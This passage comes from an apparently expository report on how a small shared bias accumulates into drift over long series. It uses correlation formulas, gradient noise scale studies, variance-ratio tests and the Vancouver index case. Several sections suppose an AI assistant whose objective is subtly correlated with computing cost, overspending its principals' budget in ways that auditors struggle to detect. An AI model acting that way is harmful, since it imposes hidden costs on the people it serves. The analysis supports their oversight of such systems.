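### The smallest correlation that is enough

For a given number of choices, solving z = r × i × √n for r gives the smallest correlation that produces a chosen z:

r = z / (i × √n)

| Number of choices | Top half, z = 1 | Top half, z = 2 | Top half, z = 4 | Top hundredth, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.038 |
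| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.0038 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.00038 |

As with the biased coin, the total has the same sign as the drift in 84% of series at z = 1, 98% at z = 2, and all but about 1 in 30,000 at z = 4. "Dominates" is a fair description from about z = 2 onward.

In principle, any correlation, however small, can dominate given enough choices, since each hundredfold increase in their number cuts the required r to a tenth. Over 100 choices, r must be large enough that someone comparing a few dozen options might well notice that the better-scoring ones cost more. Over a million choices, an r of 0.0025 is enough, even though the score then accounts for less than a thousandth of one percent of the variance in cost.

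Whether a series gets that long depends on whose choices it includes. One assistant making 100 choices a day needs 27 years to make a million, but a thousand copies with the same objective together need ten days, if their effects add to the same total.

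## What partial correlation between the objectives implies

An assistant that keeps one objective can push the computing bill steadily in one direction, while a series of new, unrelated objectives barely pushes it. Objectives that partly agree fall in between. Over a long series, even a small correlation can make the total depart far from the square-root law, because the total's growth depends less on the size of the correlation than on whether it persists between steps that are far apart.

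### When every pair of steps is equally correlated

Suppose that the effects of any two steps on the tracked quantity have the same correlation ρ, however far apart the steps are. The variance of the total is again a set of squares plus a set of cross products. The n squares still average σ², but the n(n − 1) cross products now average ρσ² instead of zero. Together they give

variance of the total = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

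After n steps, the variance of the total is nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The factor nσ² alone gives the square-root law, and the bracket is the amount by which correlation multiplies the variance. With ρ = 0.01, the term (n − 1)ρ is 0.09 after 10 steps, 0.99 after 100 and about 100 after 10,000, so the correlated part of the variance matches the independent part after about 1/ρ = 100 steps. After 10,000 steps the spread is about 1,005σ, compared with 100σ for uncorrelated steps. From then on the spread is close to nσ√ρ, so doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the spread.

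A correlation of 0.01 is almost impossible to see in any one pair of steps, since one step accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the variance in the other, but 10,000 steps form nearly 50 million pairs.

Medical statisticians use the same expression when a trial assigns whole clinics to a treatment instead of individual patients. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, call it the design effect. If each clinic has n patients and the correlation between two patients in the same clinic is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as many patients as it would if they were uncorrelated. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical correlations of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. At 0.05, with 20 people per group, the factor is 1.95. *Key considerations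 for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that even a low correlation can matter when the groups are large.

By that standard, a series of 10,000 choices is like a single very large clinic. With ρ = 0.01, its average is about as precise as the average of 99 uncorrelated steps, and adding more steps cannot raise that number above 100.

The formula for arrows in the previous section, n + n(n − 1)a², is a special case of this one, with σ = 1 and ρ = a². However, the arrows shared a known direction, and equally correlated steps don't necessarily share one.

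### A bias that differs from run to run

In the formula above, the spread of the total around its mean grows in proportion to n, as drift does, even though the mean itself may be zero. An example with two coins shows how this can happen.

One coin lands heads 51% of the time and another 49%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it 10,000 times, moving a marker up one step for heads and down one step for tails. Before the pick, every toss has an even chance of heads, and the final position averages zero over many repetitions. But in each repetition the marker drifts toward either +200 or −200, with a random spread of 100. The tosses are slightly correlated because a head is weak evidence that the 51% coin was picked. The correlation is 0.02², or 0.0004, and the formula gives a spread over all repetitions of about 224.

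The assistant that draws one objective at random and keeps it is in the same position. Suppose the objective's correlation with cost is equally likely to be +0.05 or −0.05. The costs of any two top-half choices then have a correlation ρ of about 0.0016, and 1/ρ is 628. This is also the crossover count n* for a known bias of 40 cents per choice. After 10,000 choices, a typical run is about $4,000 above or below the default.

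A finance department can budget for a bias it knows in advance, but not for one drawn afresh for each run, because it can't forecast the sign. If it audits a hundred runs and looks only at their average cost, it will probably find nothing unusual, even though about half of them overspent by roughly $4,000.

A single run includes everything that shares one draw of the objective, which for copies of one AI model may be every copy. Suppose a thousand assistants make 10,000 choices each and all their costs fall on the same budget. If each assistant draws its own objective, the biases mostly cancel and the total has a spread of about $130,000. If they all share a single draw, the total ends about $4 million above or below the default.

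A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows how general the two-coin picture is. A series is exchangeable if reordering its steps leaves all probabilities unchanged. De Finetti proved that a series which stays exchangeable however far one extends it behaves as if a hidden common factor were drawn first and each step were then drawn independently, given that factor. The correlation between two steps is then the share of the variance that comes from the factor's effect on the average step, so it can't be negative. Rutterford and colleagues likewise interpret their ρ as the share of variance between clusters. A constant ρ of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a hidden bias per step that varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1σ.

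The theorem doesn't identify the factor, which might be the model's training, the user's habits or a mixture of many things. It also applies only to exchangeable series that could continue indefinitely. Cards dealt from a single deck are exchangeable, but the deck runs out. Each red card makes the next one slightly less likely to be red, and no hidden factor can reproduce that. The theorem also doesn't apply if neighbouring steps resemble each other more than distant ones do, because order then matters and the series isn't exchangeable.

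Known and run-specific biases can occur together. Suppose every choice has a known bias of 0.04σ and ρ is 0.01. The mean of the total grows as 0.04nσ and its spread across runs grows as 0.1nσ, so the ratio of mean to spread levels off at 0.4. Almost all of the movement within a long run is drift, but if the hidden factor is normally distributed, the total has the same sign as the known bias in only about 66% of runs, no matter how long they last.

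### Correlation that fades with distance

A user may spend the morning editing video, when every plan uses a lot of resources, and the afternoon writing letters, when none does. Resource use is then similar for choices made close together but largely unrelated for choices a month apart.

Suppose neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9 and each further step of distance multiplies it by 0.9 again, so that steps two apart have a correlation of 0.81. To find the variance of a long series, take a typical step and add up its correlations with every step, including itself:

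1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 1 + 2 × 9 = 19

The 2 is there because a typical step has neighbours on both sides. Because the sum in brackets converges, the correlation multiplies the variance by at most 19 and the spread by at most √19, or about 4.4. The series behaves like independent blocks of 19 identical steps, so its spread still grows with the square root of the number of blocks, as it would for single independent steps.

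A constant correlation of 0.01 has a much weaker effect than the fading correlation at first, but its factor, 1 + (n − 1) × 0.01, keeps growing and passes 19 after about 1,800 steps. The fading correlation is already below 0.01 for steps 44 apart, and in a long series almost all pairs of steps are further apart than that.

Some correlations fade too slowly for the sum to converge. Let the correlation between steps k apart be proportional to k^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The sum of the first n terms then grows as n^(1−α), so the variance of the total grows as n × n^(1−α), or n^(2−α), and the spread grows as

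n^(1 − α/2)

*Convergence of long-memory discrete k-th order Volterra processes* (2014) states the same result in terms of the Hurst exponent, H = 1 − α/2. Growth is close to the square-root law when α is close to 1 and nearly linear when α is close to 0. Statisticians say a series has long memory if its correlations add up without limit, and short memory otherwise.

The table gives the spread of the total in units of σ for steps with zero mean.

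| Steps | Unrelated | 0.9 between neighbours, fading geometrically | 0.1 between neighbours, fading as 1/√k | Constant 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 41 | 18 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 436 | 523 | 1,005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4,359 | 16,352 | 100,005 |

After 100 steps, the three correlated series rank in the same order as their neighbour correlations, but after 10,000 steps the order is reversed. Someone who measured only how similar each choice is to the next would therefore get the long-run ranking backwards.

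Fading correlation also affects how soon the drift from a known bias exceeds the spread, because the formula for n* holds only for uncorrelated noise. In the computing-bill example, noise with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring choices raises the crossover from 628 choices to about 12,000, and the drift-to-spread ratio z after 10,000 choices falls from 4 to 0.9. If the correlation fades as 1/√k, as in the table, the crossover comes after about 29,000 choices. From there z grows only as the fourth root of n, so tripling it takes about a hundred times as many choices. In both cases the drift eventually exceeds the spread, which did not happen for the known bias with constant ρ.

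### Evidence for long memory

Slowly fading correlation first attracted attention in the study of rivers. *A brief history of long memory* (Graves, Gramacy and colleagues, 2014) recounts how Harold Hurst, a hydrologist working on the Nile, tried to calculate how large a reservoir must be to even out a river's flow over many years. He measured how far a river's cumulative flow rose above and fell below the total that a constant average flow would have produced, then divided that range by the standard deviation of the yearly flows. If the yearly flows were unrelated, the result should grow as the square root of the number of years.

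In 1951 Hurst published results for 690 series, including river levels, rainfall, tree rings and sunspots. On average, the range grew as the 0.72 power of the length of the record. At that rate, a period a hundred times as long needs a reservoir about 28 times as large, compared with 10 times under the square-root law. A dam designed on the usual assumption that years are unrelated could be too low.

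The figure of 0.72 is unreliable because Hurst forced his fitted lines through a fixed starting point. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the hydrologist James Wallis later dropped that constraint and still found significant evidence of long memory in many of the same kinds of data. Mandelbrot had also built a model with slowly fading correlations that reproduces Hurst's growth indefinitely.

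There are other possible explanations besides long memory. As Graves and colleagues relate, the statistician Patrick Moran argued in 1959 that Hurst's series might be too short. Strong correlation between neighbouring years can make a total grow faster than the square root of time for a while, before growth slows to the square-root rate. Mandelbrot objected that no one had observed this slowdown in hydrology. In 1983, Bhattacharya and colleagues showed that short-memory noise plus a gradual trend can also produce the effect. A fixed bias can't, because Hurst's method subtracts each series' average, which removes any constant bias.

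These explanations fit the same record but predict different growth beyond it. A short-memory series will return to square-root growth, a long-memory series won't, and a trend may continue or stop. So an exponent above one half, observed over a limited span, doesn't justify extrapolating the same curve to a span a hundred times longer.

Long memory is common enough that the square-root law shouldn't be a default for data recorded over time. *A functional Breuer-Major theorem under finite variance* (2026) notes that correlations in many observed series fade too slowly for the standard assumption of weak dependence. It also notes that transforming the data can change this rate. In financial data, for example, correlations fade more slowly for the size of price changes than for the changes themselves.

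A series can also have long memory when its squared deviations do not. If normally distributed steps have correlations that fade as k^(−0.7), the correlations between their squared deviations fade as k^(−1.4), which has a finite sum. An auditor who adds up squared deviations from the expected cost would then see ordinary square-root noise, even though the spending itself has long memory. Different quantities in the same series can also differ in memory. *The central limit theorem for a sequence of random processes* (2015) treats a case where the total's growth rate varies from one coordinate to another. Short memory in the length of an assistant's emails is therefore not evidence of short memory in its spending.

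### Steps that cancel

Negative correlation between steps slows the growth of the total's spread. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of −0.9, and the correlation fades geometrically with alternating signs, the total's variance is about one nineteenth of what uncorrelated steps would give. After 10,000 steps, the spread is about 23σ instead of 100σ.

Cancellation can even be complete. Suppose an assistant's spending differs from plan by a random amount each month, and the next month it reverses all of that difference while making a new one. Neighbouring months then have a correlation of −0.5, and months further apart have none. A typical month's correlations with itself and its two neighbours add up to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The spread of the running total stops growing because every difference except the latest cancels.

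Cancellation depends on each step opposing a few particular others, because a large number of steps can't all strongly oppose one another. The variance of a total is never negative, so if every pair of steps has the same correlation ρ, then ρ can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.0001 for 10,000 steps. A designer who wants objectives to cancel has to pair them deliberately, since collecting a wide variety of them can at best bring the average correlation down to about zero.

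Cancelling noise also leaves a known bias unchanged, because means add regardless of correlation, but it makes the bias visible sooner. With a correlation of −0.9 between neighbouring choices, the computing bill's accumulated drift, at 40 cents per choice, equals the noise after about 41 choices instead of 628. A steady total is therefore a good sign if the correction also acts on the accumulated drift. Otherwise, it shows only that the noise has gone.

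### Rotating through a pool of objectives

A designer might switch between objectives to keep any single flaw from accumulating. Suppose there are k objectives, each with its own flaw, and the flaws point in perpendicular directions. Each step has length 1, with a component of length a along the current objective's flaw and the rest in an unrelated direction.

After n steps, each objective has been in use for about n/k of them and has contributed a drift of na/k along its own flaw. By Pythagoras, k perpendicular drifts of that length combine to √k × na/k, or

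distance from drift = na/√k

With one objective, the drift would have been na. A pool of 100 therefore cuts it to a tenth, but it still grows in proportion to n, because each objective keeps coming back and pushes the same way as before. Setting the drift equal to the diffusion, √n, gives a crossover at

n = k/a²

For a = 0.1, the crossover moves from about 100 steps with one objective to about 10,000 with a pool of 100. The equal-correlation formula gives the same answer. If each step draws its objective at random from a pool of k, two steps share an objective with probability 1/k, in which case their similarity averages a². The average similarity over all pairs is therefore ρ = a²/k, which puts the crossover at 1/ρ = k/a² steps.

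Rotation reduces a harm more when only one objective promotes it. That objective's flaw accumulates to only na/k, which is a hundredth of the original drift in a pool of 100. Rotation doesn't reduce the drift from a flaw that all the objectives share. If each objective also has a flaw of length b in a common direction, perhaps because the same team wrote them all, the total drift is n√(b² + a²/k), which can't fall below nb. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, the shared flaw contributes as much as all the separate ones combined at k = 100, and enlarging the pool to 10,000 would reduce the total drift by only about 29%.

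Retiring objectives after a fixed number of choices keeps their combined pull on the bill from growing relative to the natural spread. Suppose again that each objective's correlation with cost is random, with mean zero and spread s = 0.05. If the assistant uses each objective for m top-half choices and then discards it, their combined pull is typically i × s × √m natural spreads. For m = 100, that is 0.4 natural spreads, however long the series. A pool of 100 objectives used in rotation also gives about 0.4 after 10,000 choices, because each has been used 100 times. After a million choices, the pool gives 4, while discarding objectives still gives 0.4.

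### Agreement between objectives and agreement with a harm

So far ρ has described how similar two steps are in their effects. People who worry about correlated objectives are often thinking instead of how similarly two objectives score the same options. Let c be the average of this score correlation over all pairs of choices in the series. The drift in a particular quantity depends on r, the correlation between each objective's scores and that quantity, so c is not a measure of danger.

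Objectives can be strongly correlated because they share a harmless aim. Suppose thousands of users all want clearly laid-out documents, and their objectives have a score correlation of 0.9. If neither clear layout nor anything else in the objectives affects computing costs, r is zero and those costs have no drift.

Objectives can also disagree about nearly everything and still shift a third quantity in the same direction. For example, one user may want long reports and another short ones, while both slightly prefer plans that use a paid search tool. Each objective can have a correlation of 0.05 with cost even if their correlation with each other is −0.995. Over 10,000 choices, an assistant that alternates between them raises the cost by the same average amount as one that serves a single user, with a z of 4.

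An objective can be similar to a safe one and still be unsafe. If the safe objective has no correlation with cost, another objective whose scores have a 0.9 correlation with the safe one's can still have a correlation with cost of up to √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. That is nearly nine times the correlation that led to the assistant's extra $4,000.

There is one firm connection between c and r. Put all the objectives' scores on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1, and add up the n scores that each option receives. By the equal-correlation formula, which needs only the average correlation, the sum has a variance of n(1 + (n − 1)c). The sum's correlation with cost can't exceed 1, and this limits the average r to

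average r ≤ √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n)

Multiplying this by i√n gives a limit on z of i√(1 + (n − 1)c). If c is zero, top-half choices can't shift the expected total of any quantity by more than 0.80 natural spreads, however many choices there are. The limit applies even to harms no one has thought of, provided the kind of options stays the same and the effects add.

The condition is very demanding, though. A z of 4 after 10,000 choices requires a c of only about 0.0024. The case of the two users with opposite tastes meets this requirement, because half of all pairs of choices serve the same user and have a score correlation of 1, which brings the average to 0.0025. At c = 0.3 the limit on z is about 44, so the bill could drift severely or not at all.

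## Measuring the shared component in a real series

So far we have treated r, a or ρ as known. In practice we have to estimate them, and a component that makes up 1% of each step is hard to detect. But researchers who train neural networks routinely measure components this small.

### When every example has its own objective

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network processes examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text, and its error on each one is scored as a loss. An example's gradient points in the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on that example fastest, and its length is how fast the loss rises in that direction. Training moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

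Each example therefore supplies its own small objective, and a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck call for mostly unrelated changes. Let G be the average gradient over all examples, which is the part they share. Let tr(Σ) be the average squared distance between one example's gradient and G, or equivalently the sum of the variances of all the gradient's components. The gradient noise scale is

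tr(Σ)/|G|²

The ratio tr(Σ)/|G|² is the crossover count n*. If we add up the gradients of n unrelated examples without moving the parameters, the shared part has length n|G| and the random part has a typical length of √(n × tr(Σ)). These are equal when n = tr(Σ)/|G|². For arrows of length 1, |G| is a and tr(Σ) is 1 − a², which gives the earlier formula (1 − a²)/a². Because tr(Σ) includes the noise in every direction, this threshold applies to total distance. Drift along one particular direction can dominate at a much smaller n.

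The name comes from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), which used the ratio to choose a batch size, the number of examples whose gradients a computer averages before each update. When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, each update is mostly noise, but many updates together still move the network in the right direction. Extra examples barely improve the direction once the batch is much larger. On tasks from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten.

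### Estimating it from two batch sizes

Averaging many gradients and measuring the length of the result overestimates the shared component, because the noise never cancels completely. The average of 10,000 unrelated arrows of length 1 still has a typical length of 0.01, even though they have no shared component.

McCandlish and colleagues correct for this with a second batch size. The squared length of a batch's average gradient is, on average, |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, where B is the batch size. Two batch sizes give two equations for the two unknowns:

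1. Average the gradients in batches of 100 examples and record the squared length of each average. Suppose these squared lengths have a mean of 11.
2. Merge the batches in groups of eight, so that each has 800 examples, and do the same. Suppose the mean is now 2.25.
3. The difference, 8.75, comes from noise alone. It equals tr(Σ) × (1/100 − 1/800), so tr(Σ) is 1,000.
4. Subtract the remaining noise from the larger batch's figure. |G|² is 2.25 − 1,000/800, or 1.
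5. The noise scale is 1,000/1, which corresponds to a shared component a of about 0.03.

Large training runs provide both numbers with almost no extra computation. Each processor computes an average gradient for its share of the batch, and the system then averages these gradients across processors, so engineers only need to compare gradient lengths before and after the averaging across processors.

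The subtraction is very sensitive to error when the noise scale is much larger than the batch sizes. With a noise scale of 100,000 and |G|² still 1, the two means would be 1,001 and 126, and underestimating the second by 1% would make the estimate of |G|² negative. McCandlish and colleagues therefore average |G|² and tr(Σ) separately over many updates before dividing. Averaging the ratios instead would tend to overestimate the noise scale.

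If each small batch is a single example, the estimate of |G|² is the average dot product between the gradients of different examples. This average leaves out the squared length of each gradient, which contains the noise. For steps of length 1, the average is the pairwise correlation ρ, so the method works for any series whose steps can be recorded individually.

### How little the examples agree

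*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs: 180 of image classifiers, 178 of language models, and 75 of diffusion models, which generate images. The networks had between 11 million and one billion parameters. Including development, the runs took about 200,000 hours of processor time.

| Type of network | Noise scale | Value used for the next columns | Shared component a | Typical angle between one gradient and G |
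|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | up to about a million tokens | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 89.9° |
| Image classifier | up to tens of thousands of images | 30,000 | 0.006 | 89.7° |
| Diffusion model | hundreds of images | 300 | 0.06 | 86.7° |

(A token is a word or piece of a word. Since real gradients differ in length, a is here the length of G divided by the root-mean-square length of a single gradient.)

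The language models were trained on 20 billion tokens of text, which is 20,000 times the crossover count at a noise scale of a million tokens. If G kept a fixed direction, drift would exceed diffusion by a factor of about 140. G turns as the network learns, so the real advantage is smaller, but the very small push that training examples share is clearly enough to turn random numbers into a working language model.

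The figure for single tokens needs a correction because tokens in the same document are not independent. Processors handle whole documents, so the estimator compares documents, and expressing the result in tokens only multiplies it by the document length. At 4,096 tokens per document, a million tokens is 244 documents, each with a shared component of about 0.06. If tokens within a document had a correlation of 0.01, the design effect from the previous section would be 42. A single token would then have a noise scale of about 24,000 and a shared component of 0.006 instead of 0.001. Forecasting depends on the number of unrelated units, which is closer to the number of documents.

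The noise scale also grows during training as G shrinks. In the 2018 measurements, a language model's noise scale began at about 1,000 tokens and averaged 150,000 over the run. It also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Aach and colleagues found that multiplying the learning rate by 8 or 16 changed the noise scale of the same language model by nearly a factor of ten. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size to a sixteenth partway through a run, the noise scale rose sixteenfold until they restored the ratio. A shared component measured while a system takes small steps may therefore be wrong for the same system taking large ones. However, well-tuned runs have similar noise scales, as do networks of different sizes at the same loss.

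The noise scale has a mixed record as a guide to batch size. Aach and colleagues found it too high for classifiers and too low for the other two kinds of network, though they ran most settings only once. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found it too low by several orders of magnitude for two language models. They point out that using it this way assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in all directions, while language models usually train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates. The ratio is still n* for the raw gradients, but Adam's steps differ from them.

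### A theorem about drift and diffusion in training

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) apply the distinction to a network's predictions on examples outside its training set. They split each batch's gradient into its mean, given the training so far, and a fluctuation around that mean. Over N updates with learning rate η and batch size b, the means change the predictions by at most an amount proportional to ηN, while the fluctuations typically change them by an amount proportional to η√(N/b).

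These are the same rates, n and √n, as for independent steps, but the theorem also covers dependent steps. The size of one update's fluctuation can depend on all the earlier updates. The proof requires only that the fluctuation has mean zero given those updates, which makes the cross products between fluctuations average to zero.

The theorem also covers directions in which there is nothing real to learn. Suppose some training labels are wrong at random. Their pulls cancel on average over all possible examples, but not exactly in a given training set. With m examples, the leftover pull is typically proportional to 1/√m, and it recurs on every pass through the data. Its effect therefore grows as ηN/√m, in proportion to the number of updates, as does the accidental bias of an assistant that draws one objective at random and keeps it. Longer training doesn't reduce this false drift relative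 to real drift, but a hundred times as much data typically reduces it to a tenth.

The result assumes that the network's predictions respond smoothly to changes in its parameters and that the fluctuations have bounded variance. The 1/√m rate also requires that replacing any two training examples change the gradient in question by no more than about 1/m. The bound on drift is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee steady linear growth. A mean gradient that never vanishes produces such growth only if it also keeps pointing in roughly the same direction.

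From related mathematics Litman and Guo derive a rule for each parameter. Let μ be the average of that parameter's gradient over a batch of b examples and σ² the variance within the batch. The rule updates the parameter only if

μ² > σ²/(b − 1)

Rearranging the terms shows that μ² − σ²/(b − 1) is the average cross product between different examples in the batch. A parameter therefore moves only if a step based on the other examples would, on average, lower the loss on the example left out. With 101 examples and σ = 1.5, the threshold for μ² is 0.0225, so a mean of 0.2 passes and a mean of 0.1 does not.

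In this report's terms, a parameter passes the rule when the batch is larger than its estimated n*, which means its estimated z is above 1. The test is lenient, since in a large batch a parameter whose true mean gradient is zero still passes by chance about 32% of the time. In practice, Litman and Guo replace the exact batch statistics with running averages, which require storing one extra number per parameter.

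In their experiments, a small network learning modular division reached 95% accuracy on unseen problems after 5,950 updates with the rule and 29,450 without it. They also trained a half-billion-parameter language model on judgments of which of two answers is better, after deliberately reversing 30% of them. The model's accuracy at predicting unreversed judgments rose from 0.566 to 0.641, and the model stayed about three times closer to its starting behaviour. These are small, very noisy systems, where a filter of this kind can remove the most noise.

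### When only the running total is visible

An outside auditor may see only a running total, such as a computing bill after each of 10,000 choices. One approach is to take every stretch of k steps in the record and average the squared change over the stretch. For unrelated steps with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average is

kσ² + k²μ²

For the coin that lands heads 51% of the time, the mean squared displacement is 104 at a lag of 100 tosses, 5,000 at a lag of 2,500, and 50,000 at a lag of 10,000. It grows roughly in proportion to the lag k at short lags and to k² at long lags, and the linear and quadratic terms are equal at n* = 2,500. Correlated steps can also make the curve bend upward, so the bend alone doesn't prove that there is drift.

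The variance-ratio test separates the two explanations. It divides the variance of k-step changes by k times the variance of single steps. Variance measures departures from the mean, so a constant drift doesn't affect it, and the ratio is 1 for uncorrelated steps with or without drift. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, the ratio is 1.9 at two steps, 7.3 at ten and 17.2 at a hundred, and levels off at 19. With long memory, the ratio keeps rising as k grows. For the assistant that reverses each month's difference from plan in the following month, the ratio is 1/k, which falls toward zero.

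A ratio near 1 and an upward-bending curve together point to drift. If the ratio is well above 1, the auditor should multiply σ√n by the square root of the ratio before deciding whether a total is surprising. That correction reduced the computing bill's z from 4 to 0.9 in the previous section.

The test becomes less precise as the lag grows. For 10,000 unrelated steps, chance moves the ratio by about 0.01 at a lag of two, 0.11 at a lag of 100 and 0.36 at a lag of 1,000. The record contains only ten separate stretches of 1,000 steps, so a correlation that fades slowly enough to matter mainly at that scale can easily go undetected.

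### Why finer records don't help

More detailed logs don't improve an auditor's estimate of drift. The estimated drift per unit of time is the final total minus the starting total, divided by the time between them. Every reading in between cancels, so a bill recorded each second gives the same estimate as one recorded only at the beginning and the end.

Researchers in finance have long faced this problem. In *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, Merton (1980) observed that market data yield far more accurate estimates of variance than of average return. He wrote that even if the average return never changed, estimating it accurately would take a very long history. Jacquier (2013) explained to investment professionals that sampling more often improves the estimate of volatility, but only a longer span of data improves the estimate of the mean.

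Suppose that shares return an average of 8% a year more than safe bonds, with a standard deviation of 20%. After 25 years, the estimate of that average has a standard error of 4 percentage points, whether it uses annual or daily prices. Daily prices do improve the estimate of the standard deviation, reducing its standard error from about 14% of its value to about 1%. This is because each short change adds information about the variance, while the estimate of the average depends only on the sum of the changes over the whole period.

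More choices do help, because each one contributes another step. More readings per choice don't.

### How long a run must be

The standard test for drift subtracts the default from the total and divides the difference by its natural spread, σ√n. The result varies with a standard deviation of 1, around zero if there is no drift and around z if there is. So z measures both how much the drift dominates and how strong the evidence for it is, and a single run reveals a drift only at about the time it starts to dominate.

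At the usual 5% level, drift is significant if the test result is more than 1.96 from zero. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, z has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. Since z² = n/n*, this takes 7.8n* steps, or roughly 8n*.

| Length of run | z | Chance of detecting the drift | Choices in the computing-bill example | Expected extra cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n* | 1 | 17% | 628 | $250 |
| 4n* | 2 | 52% | 2,500 | $1,000 |
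| 8n* | 2.8 | 81% | 5,000 | $2,000 |
| 16n* | 4 | 98% | 10,000 | $4,000 |

A weaker bias takes longer to detect and does more damage by then, since the drift accumulated after 8n* steps is 8σ²/μ, which rises as the bias gets smaller. If the assistant's correlation with cost were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the auditor would need about 500,000 choices to detect it, and the expected extra cost by then would be $20,000.

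These figures are optimistic in two ways. They assume the auditor knows the default cost of a plan. If the auditor has to estimate it from a second, equally long series of random choices, the noise in the comparison doubles and each series needs about 16n* steps. They also assume the auditor chose the bill in advance. Someone who watches 100 quantities at the 5% level should expect five false alarms, and keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% raises the required length to about 19n*.

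An auditor who can see every option, including the ones the assistant rejected, can measure the correlation r between score and cost. Detecting an r of 0.05 with the same 80% power takes about 3,100 options. If each choice offers 20 options and they vary independently, that is about 160 choices, by which point the expected extra cost is about $60. An auditor who sees only the total bill needs nearly 5,000 choices. However, estimating from the options assumes a straight-line relation between score and cost, and estimating from the total does not require this assumption.

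### When repeated runs help

If several runs have the same bias and unrelated noise, their steps can be pooled. A hundred runs of 100 steps give as much evidence of drift as one run of 10,000. Short parallel runs can therefore reveal a drift before any single run is long enough for the drift to matter.

Pooling runs is much less effective if a hidden factor gives each run its own bias. In the earlier example, with a known bias of 0.04σ per step and a ρ of 0.01, the ratio of mean to spread never exceeds 0.4 in one run. Detecting that bias therefore takes at least (2.8/0.4)² = 49 runs, however long each one is. If the biases average zero across runs, as with the two coins, adding runs will not make the average significant.

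The spread between runs is more informative in that case. With the two coins, totals after 10,000 tosses have a spread of about 224, compared with 100 for a fair coin, and a few dozen runs are enough to show the difference. The wider spread shows that individual runs have their own biases, and a long record of one run then shows the direction of its bias.

Runs that all share one draw of the factor can mislead in a different way. A thousand copies of the same AI model may give a very precise estimate of that model's bias, but they count as only one observation of how bias varies between models.

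### A dominant direction in pure noise

The tests above need a quantity to track. When each step changes thousands of things at once, a natural choice is the position along a direction computed from the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of positions varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers have used PCA to plot the path of a network's parameters during training. The first two directions typically capture most of the variation, which looks like strong evidence of a common push.

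Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk with no drift produces the same pattern. When the walk is long and has many more dimensions than steps, the k-th principal component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first holds about 61% and the first two together about 76%. The position along the first component follows half a cosine wave, from one extreme at the start of the walk to the other at the end. Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

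Although the steps have no favoured direction, the positions vary most along one, because each position is the sum of all the steps before it. Positions close together in time share nearly all of their steps, while positions at opposite ends of the walk share few. The largest contrast in the data is therefore between early and late positions, and PCA finds the direction that separates them. Another walk of the same kind would give an unrelated direction with the same fraction of the variance.

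If the walk has a real drift, the first component captures it once the walk is long enough. A dominant component can therefore appear with or without drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their theory with the training of a simple linear model and a large image-recognition network, and found that the distribution of variance resembled that of a random walk with drift. This is consistent with the noise-scale measurements, which show directly that the gradients share a component.

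A safer check is to compare the direction of the displacement over the first half of the series with that over the second half. For 1,000 unrelated steps spread evenly over 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the two displacements is typically within about 0.01 of zero. If each step has a shared component of 0.1, the cosine is about 0.83. Like the two-batch estimator, this comparison works because it uses only cross products between different steps. It fails if long memory correlates the noise in the two halves.

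## Cases where a bias too small to notice in one term decided the sum

If a long sum is large because its terms share a bias, then removing the bias and leaving the noise should make the sum grow only as the square root of the number of terms. In each case below, people found the bias and could compare the sum with and without it.

### A stock index that lost half its value

The Vancouver Stock Exchange launched an index of its share prices at 1,000 points in January 1982. By November 1983 the index had fallen to about 520, although share prices had risen overall. Accounts differ slightly in the figures but agree on the cause. After each trade, a computer adjusted the previous value of the index and cut off everything beyond the third decimal place. Recalculated with proper rounding, the index came to nearly 1,100.

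Cutting off the extra digits loses between 0 and 0.001 points at each update, or 0.0005 on average, so a loss of 575 points takes about 1.15 million updates. By the usual account, there were about 3,000 updates a day, or roughly 1.4 million over 22 months of trading, so the bias was large enough to explain the whole fall. Rounding to the nearest thousandth would have produced errors that vary just as much but average zero, and 1.15 million of those typically add up to 0.3 points.

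The lost fraction has a mean of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.00029, so the bias is larger than its own noise and the crossover count n* is less than one. But market movements hid it. At 3,000 updates a day, the index lost about 1.5 points a day to truncation. If ordinary trading moved it by 1%, or 10 points, a day, the accumulated loss took about 44 trading days to match the market's random movement. By the 8n* rule, someone who saw only the published index would have needed about 350 trading days to detect the loss, though recalculating the index from share prices could have revealed it within days.

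### Training that collapsed after several thousand steps

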